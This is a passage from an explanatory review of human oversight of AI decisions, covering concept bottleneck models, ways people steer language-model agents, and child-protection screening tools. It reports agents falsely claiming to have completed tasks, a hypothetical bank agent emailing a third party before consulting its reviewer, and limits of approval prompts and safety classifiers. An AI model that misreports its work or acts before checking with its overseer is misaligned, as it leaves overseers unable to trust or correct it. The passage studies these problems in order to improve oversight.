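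An ordinary neural network with no named features classified 88 per cent of all the robots correctly. The fully corrected model scored about 4 percentage points higher with the right list of features and about 2 points lower with the incomplete one. Given the incomplete list, three more elaborate designs, which can pass on information from outside the list, did not beat the ordinary network either.

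In the loan model, an applicant on unpaid parental leave would be in much the same position as the robots with unfamiliar feet. She has no wages now but will have them again in the spring, so neither value of "stable income" describes her situation well. The employee can choose the value that does her less harm, but he cannot enter her real circumstances into the model.

### Hidden information in a named feature

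A named feature can also carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. This can happen because g usually produces a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and small differences in this number can encode other information.

Suppose the bank trains g and f together on past loans, and borrowers from one district repaid less often. g may learn to give applicants from that district 0.6 for stable income and otherwise identical applicants from elsewhere 0.9. The employee's screen rounds both to "yes". But f uses the unrounded numbers, so the first group gets a probability of 0.67 and a refusal, and the second gets 0.79 and a loan. The model is using the postcode through the value labelled "stable income", and an employee who checks the features will find nothing wrong.

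*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two forms of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the true value of a feature, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the outcome the model should predict. In task leakage, I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), so the representation reveals more about the outcome than the true value does. In inter-concept leakage, the representation reveals too much about another feature.

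One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than the true features alone would allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as this excess accuracy. If knowing an applicant's true income stability and default history allowed at most 80 per cent accuracy, and the bank's model reached 86 per cent, the other 6 points would have to come from other information. The measure does not apply to models deliberately given a side channel for extra information.

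Leakage also affects corrections. When the employee confirms "stable income" by setting it to exactly 1, he erases any other information the number contained. This helps the applicant from the disadvantaged district, whose probability rises from 0.67 to 0.82. On average, though, a model that relied on that information will predict less accurately without it.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a concept bottleneck model they trained on robot features that another AI system had labelled. The model classified 71.9 per cent of the robots correctly, but only 53.6 per cent after they replaced every feature value with the true one. To find out why, they rounded the model's own feature values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers about the features, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been using information in the unrounded numbers.

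Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because lists of features are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model that uses nothing else will be less accurate. In this view, leakage is "benign" if the model remains accurate and corrections still improve its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging this by training the model to predict accurately when it receives the true value of every feature.

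This argument is weaker for decisions that people have a right to contest. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was the problem when it was partly her postcode, she will dispute the wrong thing. In reply to a similar objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if the list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga also treats unfair shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. But if a model has no leakage, the bank can at least say truthfully which features the model used.

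Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage and still perform much worse when someone corrects its intermediate values. They focus mainly on partial corrections, since a model may have hundreds of features and a reviewer will check only a few.

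Partial corrections can mislead even in the loan model, which has only two features and no leakage. Suppose an applicant has a stable income and a recent default, and g misses both. The model gives 0.38, and with both features corrected it would give 0.50, so she should be refused either way. But the two errors partly cancel out, so if the employee notices and corrects only the income, the model gives 0.82 and the bank makes a loan that she may be unable to repay.

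Verghese and colleagues found that training a model for the case where every feature is corrected, as Espinosa Zarlenga suggests, does not reliably prevent harm when only some are. They added a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more feature makes the prediction worse. Using both methods made harm from corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing the model's accuracy.

### Simulated corrections

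Much of the evidence that corrections improve predictions comes from simulations. Researchers take images whose features are already listed, copy the listed values into the model, and count how many more predictions are correct, so nobody has to look at an image and decide which values are wrong.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. For each photograph, they increased the model's values for the features on the list by a fixed amount. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.46 to 83.16 per cent on CUB. On CUB, the changes corrected 61 per cent of the model's errors but made 10 per cent of its correct answers wrong. When they shuffled the labels and so increased the values of the wrong features, accuracy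 on CUB fell to 53.5 per cent, which shows that the gain depended on what the features meant.

However, the lists came from an object detector, itself an AI system. For the training photographs, the detector looked only for features associated with the correct class. If Shi and colleagues produced the test lists in the same way, the corrections revealed part of the answer, which a human reviewer could not do.

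The size of the change also mattered. Increasing the values by four times as much left the model less accurate than with no corrections, at 77 per cent on ImageNet and 72 per cent on CUB. When Shi and colleagues replaced all the model's values with yes-or-no labels, accuracy dropped to 49 and 59 per cent. They attribute this partly to the detector, which had missed some features that the labels then marked as absent. A reviewer who answered yes or no for every feature could reduce accuracy in the same way.

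Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each robot feature 80 per cent of the time. With the correct list of features, the model classified 84.5 per cent of the robots correctly without help and 92.0 per cent after perfect corrections. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent when the simulated expert corrected at most one feature per robot, but only 86.0 per cent when the expert could correct all the uncertain features. More involvement is therefore not always better. One well-chosen question helped more than several because each additional answer could introduce an error.

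When a large language model made the corrections, it was also right about 80 per cent of the time, but it achieved only 11 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 42 per cent for the simulated expert. Most of its errors concerned the robots' knees, where the model being corrected most needed help. A bank that wants to know whether an employee will make good corrections should therefore test him on the features its model tends to get wrong.

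Another of their tests comes closer to an involved interaction, because the system selects what a person verifies. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 features, one for each row, column and block. When it is uncertain, it selects the features whose verification is most likely to settle the matter. On blurry images, with a target accuracy of 99 per cent, the model could decide 59 per cent of the boards alone and 71 per cent with up to three simulated verifications for each uncertain board. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results when an office checks documents that must meet many conditions at once.

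### Corrections by people

Bogani and colleagues tested human corrections in two experiments with 705 native English speakers from the UK, recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items and never learned which answers were right. The model was right about eight of the ten.

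The participants were in four groups. One had no help, one saw the model's answer, one also saw which of six features the model had detected, and one could switch those features on and off and see how the model's answer changed. For emails, the features included time pressure and a request to reply. For the birds, they included a striped chest and a white throat. In every group, the participant made the final choice. Average accuracy was as follows:

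| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that the participant can change | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, all three groups with help did significantly better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from one another. In the bird task, seeing the features improved results significantly, but seeing only the model's answer did not. Being able to change the features as well as see them added at most one percentage point. Comparing people who could change the features with people who could only see them is the fairest test of correction, because it includes those who had the option and did not use it.

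Seeing the features helped participants in the email task when the model was wrong. Participants who could see the features but not change them judged 68 per cent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. In the bird task, the groups did not differ significantly on the photographs the model got wrong.

Participants who could change features were more likely to change those the model had wrong than those it had right, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the email task, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong features and 9 per cent of the right ones. In the bird task, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent.

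About a third of the participants who could make changes never did: 31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the bird task. Excluding them made no difference to the email results. In the bird task, excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer. On the photographs that the model got wrong, it raised accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent. Participants were also right more often about birds for which they had changed a feature (88 per cent) than about the others (79 per cent). There was no such difference for emails.

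The 86 per cent is weak evidence that making corrections helps. Participants chose whether to make changes, and those who did may have been more attentive to begin with. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same self-selection did not improve the email results. The difference was also only just significant (p = 0.049). The comparison with unaided participants has a weakness too, because Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people who took part in the bird task. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the unaided group.

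Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the features, and use the option to change them. An exploratory analysis of the bird task suggests a further benefit. Among participants who could see the features but not change them, those who saw more wrong features were more likely to reject a correct answer from the model. This did not happen when participants could change the features, perhaps because they could fix the mistake without dismissing the whole result.

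Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier run two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about 70 per cent of the images. Seven of the 12 changed its features, making 93 changes in all. Those seven were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the other five were right 78.0 per cent of the time.

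Participants agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time when they changed nothing, which is more than its accuracy justified. That fell to 66 per cent agreement with its original answer when they made changes. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making changes helped participants judge how far to trust the model, although the evidence is tentative because the study had only 12 participants.

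In the second study, 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who could change features, 23 did. When participants made changes, they agreed with the model 87 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent otherwise. Part of the increase arises because Furby and colleagues counted a match with any suggestion, before or after a change, as agreement. If only the last suggestion counts, the figure is 83 per cent. The changes brought no significant gain in accuracy, so some of the extra agreement may reflect misplaced trust.

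Furby and colleagues also found that people's changes usually made the features more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's own predictions. They suspect that the models weighed the features differently than people do. In a loan decision, an employee could then enter the right facts and still get the wrong result. Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for having only 13 people in each group and for making participants use sliders to change features that could only be true or false.

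### Applying these results to decisions about rights

None of these experiments concerned credit, jobs or benefits, which is typical of the field. Skirzyński and colleagues list the ten datasets that researchers most often use to develop concept bottleneck models. These datasets cover birds, other animals, faces, skin, chests, knees, restaurant reviews and the texture of materials. The bird dataset appears in 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed.

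The experiments show that people can find wrong features but miss many of them, and that a large minority will not change anything unless asked. There is little reason to think that bank employees would be very different. But the participants had to decide for themselves when to step in, whereas in an involved interaction the system prompts the reviewer for input. Prompting might get answers from the people who made no changes, though neither study tested this.

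In a decision about rights, it is also harder to say whether a feature is correct. When two of the researchers behind the email and bird experiments labelled the features, they agreed on 90 per cent of the bird features but only 74 per cent of the email features, although they used the same definitions. "Stable income" or "needs help with washing" is probably more like "time pressure" in an email than like a bird's white throat, and corrections improved accuracy less in the email task.

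The final decision is also harder to check than a sparrow's species, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The same problem arises in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid. A person sets the weights of seven criteria and can veto the results, and the model puts households in a queue for human review without rejecting anyone. Real judgements about who deserves help first can't be checked against known correct answers, so Nowak tested the model on an invented population with known preferences. The model recovered those preferences, but Nowak has not yet trained it on real data, so nobody knows whether a reviewer who changed the weights would make the allocation fairer.

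In one respect, the experiments may underestimate what a reviewer can contribute. The participants had no extra information like the bank employee's knowledge of the resort. They saw the same email, photograph or playing cards as the model, and the dermatologists did not have the patient histories they might expect in a clinic.

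## Steering a language-model agent during its work

A language-model agent, unlike a concept bottleneck model, has no fixed list of features for a reviewer to correct. It is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses the next action, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, determines which actions the agent can take and when it must wait for a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats an agent's behaviour as a product of both the model and the harness, and a reviewer's influence also depends on both.

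Suppose the bank gives the seasonal worker's application to an agent, which has six things to do:

1. Write a plan.
2. Collect her bank statements and wage records.
3. Get a report from a credit agency.
4. Email her employer to confirm that she has a job.
5. Work out her income and recommend a decision.
6. Send her a letter.

The bank employee can agree on the plan with the agent, answer its questions, interrupt it, approve individual steps and check the result. Each of these is a real query only if different answers from him would leave different possible outputs. That depends on what the agent does with his input and how early he gives it.

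### Agreeing a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for studying how people work with agents. In the first stage, called co-planning, the agent writes a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit them, ask for a new version or accept them. The agent doesn't start on the steps until the user accepts them.

The employee can rewrite the plan, so he can replace three months of income with twelve, and delete the email to the employer because the contract for the winter is already in the file. If he could only accept or reject the plan, he could do no more than stop the agent. Being able to rewrite it makes the plan a real query, as long as the agent follows the new version. In a study with 12 users, Mozannar and colleagues found that many edited plans to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed that the agent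 did not follow their changes.

People who can edit an agent's plan do not necessarily improve it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six plans contained mistakes.

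In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it succeeded. In the alarm task, the plan was already perfect, and editing reduced the success rate from about 92 per cent to about 79. Correcting actions during the work helped most in a travel task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the success rate in that task from about 5 per cent to 23. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups did not differ significantly.

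The participants were also poor at telling which plans to trust. Among those who could not edit, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted each of the flawed plans, and people who could edit were no better at judging them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. But flaws in a better model's plan may be harder to spot, because the rest of the plan will look more competent.

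The employee also can't use some of what he knows at the planning stage. For example, he can't explain the two months without wages until somebody has found them.

### Answering the agent's questions

An agent that stops to ask what the gap means is doing what the bank's scoring system did under involved interaction. But a language model usually determines when to ask, while the scoring system's designers had set this in advance.

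Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much the timing matters. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing from the instructions and ran agents on them more than 6,000 times. Instead of waiting for the agent to ask, they supplied the missing information at a fixed point in its work. The table shows the results for one set of fairly short tasks, as the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

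| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with a missing goal does not know what to produce, for example whether the bank wants a file for a new loan or for refinancing an old one. If an input is missing, the agent does not know which data to use, such as which account her wages go into. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information remains useful until about halfway through the work, though the gain over never having it had already shrunk to three points by the 30 per cent mark. An answer near the end did more harm than good.

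Their explanation is that the agent commits itself as it works. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If six of the agent's first ten actions rested on a wrong assumption, the right answer can then be worth at most 40 per cent of its value at the start. This measure gives every action equal weight, which suits a programming task better than work on a loan file, where one email can matter more than twenty searches.

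Late answers can still help. In a set of code repair tasks where the missing information was a rule or restriction, agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases when they learned it early, 68 per cent when they learned it 90 per cent of the way through, and 56 per cent when they never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's own summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The employee's knowledge that the resort rehires its staff is closest to a fourth type of information, background knowledge of the field, but the experiments included too few cases of this type to establish much.

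In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, with the first coming on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of its sessions, with the first question coming on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An answer about a missing goal had lost most of its value long before these questions came.

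If the bank's agent consults the employee too late, it can waste work and can also do something he would have refused to allow. Suppose the agent finds the fruit farm in the applicant's bank statements, mistakes it for her current employer, and emails to ask whether she still works there. The farm replies that she does not. The agent then tells the employee that it has contacted her employer and asks whether that was all right. He would have said no, because the file contains her contract with the resort, her current employer.

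His answer can still help her get the loan, since the agent can ignore the farm's reply and use the contract. But the farm now knows that she has applied for credit, and he can't change that, so the agent has only notified him about the effect on her privacy. If the agent had also sent the refusal letter before asking him, it would have only notified him about the loan too, unless the bank was willing to reopen the case.

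Steps like this email are rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent in a lending department or benefits office would write to people much more often.

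### Interrupting and redirecting

If the employee sees the agent drafting the email to the farm, he can interrupt before it goes out. With only a stop button, he can prevent the disclosure but can't get the agent to finish the file. In Magentic-UI, he could pause the agent, either tell it to use the contract or take over its browser himself, and then let it continue. His intervention works like the answer to a question, as an unprompted correction does in the oracle model.

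A user's instruction is a real query only if the agent takes it into account, however freely the user can give it. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent on travel plans, data analysis and literature reviews, in 150 sessions. Both the user and the agent could act or send messages at any time. Users preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86 per cent of cases for travel, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for literature reviews. But 65 per cent of the sessions had communication failures, and in 40 per cent the agent lost track of the situation, for example by disregarding earlier messages.

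They also compared free intervention with making the user and the agent take turns. About 70 per cent of the professional travel planners and data analysts who tried both preferred free intervention. The quality of the results barely differed (0.84 against 0.81 for travel, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the clearer benefit was to user satisfaction.

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, interrupt it more as they gain experience. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

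That may well be true of programmers, who often gave missing technical context or corrections when they interrupted. But the figures include only the problems that users noticed. The strategy also requires someone to be watching. Several people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one remarked that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". A bank employee with forty open files would probably do the same, and would then depend on the agent to stop and ask. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of half a million completed turns, 35 per cent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

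### Editing the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer another way to steer them. If the employee reads "her income is 800 euros a month", he could change the figure to 1,700 and let the model continue from there.

In the concept bottleneck model, a correction like this had a predictable effect because the second function received only the features. A language model still has the whole file, so even after her income is corrected in the text, it may recalculate the 800 euros from the bank statements or refuse the loan because of the job changes. The written reasoning is only one influence on the answer. When researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or cut it short, the models often gave the same answer as before, though results varied widely between models and tasks. Newer models can also solve more problems without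 writing out the steps, which leaves a reviewer less to edit.

It is safer for the employee to correct the income in a separate field and have an ordinary program calculate affordability from that field alone. The bank can then check that the result reflects the corrected income.

### Approving a consequential step

Magentic-UI asks the user for approval before actions that could do lasting harm. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll down a page freely but must ask before it uploads a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. When asked, the user can only approve or refuse the action.

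Asking the employee for approval is trivial monitoring if a refusal ends the task. If the agent looks for another way to continue, the request is a query in the formal sense, but a narrow one, because the employee can only answer yes or no. The employee can reject the email to the farm but cannot tell the agent to read the contract instead, so the agent might telephone the farm next. Four of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study asked for a third option besides yes and no.

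Approval also depends on the user reading the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

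The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. But a bank employee is more like the testers, because a mistake in an applicant's file mostly hurts the applicant.

An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most users in place of manual approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but notes that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. At the bank, such a classifier could free the employee from approving every file the agent opens. It might even stop the email, because the email sends personal data outside the bank. But it is designed to detect destructive or unauthorised actions, so it would not stop the agent from calculating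 a seasonal worker's income from three months of wages.

### Checking the result

When the agent has finished, the employee can check the file. If he can only accept the recommendation or choose another, his choice is an endpoint action. In Magentic-UI he could also ask a follow-up question, and the agent would make a new plan if the answer required new work. For example, he could ask it to repeat the calculation with twelve months of income. Being able to ask this makes the check a real query, as long as the letter has not gone out.

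For this check, the employee needs to open the wage slips rather than rely on the agent's summary. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

Some participants in the Magentic-UI study noticed faults and let them pass. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Another realised that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website, but decided to trust it anyway. These were reasonable choices for people who would bear the consequences themselves, but if an employee accepts five of six wage slips, somebody else bears the consequences.

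### Success for the user and protection for the applicant

Much of the evidence that human input helps agents concerns task success. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions with known answers, using a second language model to simulate a user. The agent alone answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each problem, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly. The agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks, but the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of the tasks, so the agent's requests for help account for only part of the gain.

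The result shows that a little information from someone who knows more can help a lot, which is encouraging for the employee who knows the resort. But this experiment, and those of He, Shao and Gulati and their colleagues, defined success as completing the task correctly or satisfying the user, so they do not show that applicants would be treated more fairly. If a user at a bank wants to close files quickly, an agent that follows instructions better may refuse seasonal workers faster.

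Anthropic found that, among Claude Code sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so their tasks may have differed. The scale for rating harm used examples such as deleting data from a live database or leaking a company's source code, so a letter refusing someone a loan on the basis of the wrong income would be hard to rate on it.

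Zhu and Cai distinguish the people affected by an agent's actions from those who give it a task or operate it, and argue that affected people need their own ways to be notified, object and obtain a remedy. A study of this would have to include affected people, such as applicants whose files employees process with an agent. It could give employees files with known errors, vary whether the agent asks about the errors, and count how many applicants get the wrong decision or have their data disclosed unnecessarily.

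### Limits fixed before the agent starts

An agent that handles dozens of items an hour would lose most of its usefulness if someone had to review every step. Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the work beforehand, by writing down what the agent should respect and revising this after looking at what it did. They call this anticipatory oversight. The written document has four kinds of content, which for the bank might be:

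| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Assemble a complete and accurate file for each applicant |
| Boundaries | Do not contact an employer without the applicant's consent |
| Considerations | Regular seasonal work can be a stable source of income |
| Triggers for asking a person | Two or more months without wages |

The boundary would have prevented the email to the farm without anyone having to notice it in time. To make sure, the bank should also block such emails in the harness, because a model can misinterpret or fail to follow a written instruction.

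Reviewing many cases together can also reveal harm that no single step would show. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a professor's calendar. Each refusal seems justified, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The bank's agent might close every file that still lacks a document after seven days. Each closure would follow the rule, but together they could exclude people who can't get the document in time because their employers shut down between seasons. The employee would see only incomplete files, but a manager who compared the closures could see the pattern and change the rule.

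The new rule doesn't help applicants whose files the agent has already closed unless the bank reopens them. As Baum and Laux point out, only someone who can intervene while a case is open can change its decision. Good limits are also hard to write, because the reasons behind them have exceptions, which have their own exceptions. For example, the professor's agent may be right to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but wrong to decline one from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper.

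Baum and colleagues accept that the document and its regular reviews can become a ritual that only looks like control, and that maintaining them takes time, which the organisation has to provide. They see written limits as an addition to intervention while the agent works, with the triggers connecting the two. At the bank, the trigger about missing wages would bring in the employee for the seasonal worker's application, and the employee could explain the gap. The trigger would miss an applicant on parental leave at half pay, because she still receives money every month. The agent would take her temporary income for her normal one without asking the employee.

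## Using knowledge of context and impact to catch problems early

An employee who noticed a parental allowance on an applicant's bank statements would probably know that her low pay was temporary, or would know to ask her.

Context knowledge is information that a reviewer has about a case, its social setting or the effects of a decision, and that is missing from the system's data. Involved interaction could use this knowledge to prevent bad decisions in two ways. First, the reviewer's answers to the system's questions add the knowledge to the computation. Second, the questions show the reviewer which factors the system is considering, so he may notice an improper one before the decision is issued. There is much more evidence about the value of what reviewers know than about what they learn from the system's questions.

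### What reviewers know

Sometimes a fact is missing from the data, such as that the resort regularly rehires its staff or that families never took flights they had booked.

In other cases the fact is in the file, but the model's interpretation of it is wrong. Four job changes in two years may be a warning sign for an office worker but are normal for a seasonal one. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps getting poor marks. The teacher learns from a conversation that the student has an undiagnosed mental health problem or looks after younger siblings, and can then extend a deadline or set a different kind of assessment. The paper presents this as a case for human empathy, but the teacher was also able to talk to the student, and many reviewers have no chance to talk to the person whose case they are reviewing.

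A reviewer may also know how a decision would affect a particular person. A family refused a loan for a second car is inconvenienced, but the seasonal worker needs her car to get to the resort, so if the bank refuses her loan, she could lose the job that would have paid for it. Her credit score does not reflect this because it only estimates how likely she is to repay.

Grimon and Mills (2025) make a similar distinction in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection in Colorado. An algorithm can predict how likely a child is to come to harm, but a social worker can also consider how much good an investigation would do. For example, a child at high risk may gain little from another investigation if a social worker already visits the family every week.

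### Workers who saw the wrong score

The most detailed evidence on the value of reviewers' knowledge comes from child protection. In the United States, staff at child protection agencies decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, often within minutes. If they miss a serious case, a child stays in danger, but an unnecessary investigation can also do harm by intruding on the family.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 using records of the people named in a report, including their contact with child protection, the criminal justice system, public welfare and mental health services. The call worker sees the score, knows what the caller said, and can look up the records. If the tool rates the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or more, it labels an investigation mandatory,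 but the worker can still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero when there was something on record. This had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high, though most were only slightly wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on the workers' screens with the correct ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

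When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right. The extra investigations of underrated reports were usually worthwhile. More than half of those that workers investigated led the agency to open a case and provide services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same range.

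Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated overrated reports less often only in the highest range of scores, and only modestly so. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. A score that is too high can lead to an unnecessary investigation, so the workers' knowledge did more to protect children from being overlooked than to protect families from being investigated without good reason.

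Some of what the workers knew came from the county's database rather than from knowledge of context in the strict sense. The database still held the correct records, so a worker who looked up a family's history could see an earlier report that the tool had counted as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

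For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in the county. They found that staff used details the tool did not have about the family and the allegation. Staff also knew that the tool estimated what might happen to a child over the next two years, while they had to decide whether the child was safe now.

### Racial disparities

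Over half of all Black children in the United States go through a child protection investigation, twice the proportion for white children, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by some of the researchers involved. The county introduced the tool partly to reduce racial bias.

The researchers compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. After the county sent them better data, they repeated the analysis, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these investigation rates:

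| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The figures for the tool alone are calculated as if the county had investigated every child with a high score. It would then have investigated more children of both races, which explains some of the larger gap. But the ratio between the two rates is also higher for the tool alone (1.36) than for workers using it (1.16). The workers therefore prevented a disparity that automation would have caused, but did little to reduce the one that existed before.

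The new data also reversed the accuracy comparison. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it in the first analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison because it judges workers by how well they predict the outcomes the tool was designed to predict.

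Other research is more favourable to the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that its introduction reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that developed it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the research, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Stanford researchers estimated that the overall gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, but the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) does not list this as statistically significant.

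These findings are compatible with those of Stapleton and colleagues. The tool alone could produce more unequal decisions than the workers, and the workers could still make more equal decisions with the tool than without it.

In all of this research, workers decided whether to investigate after the tool had finished its calculation, so their decision was an endpoint action. The studies are good evidence that workers know things worth including, but they do not test whether that knowledge would be better used if workers answered several questions while the system was calculating its score.

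### Helping people use what they know

In Colorado, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool between November 2020 and March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. They could see the tool's score for only about half of the families, chosen at random.

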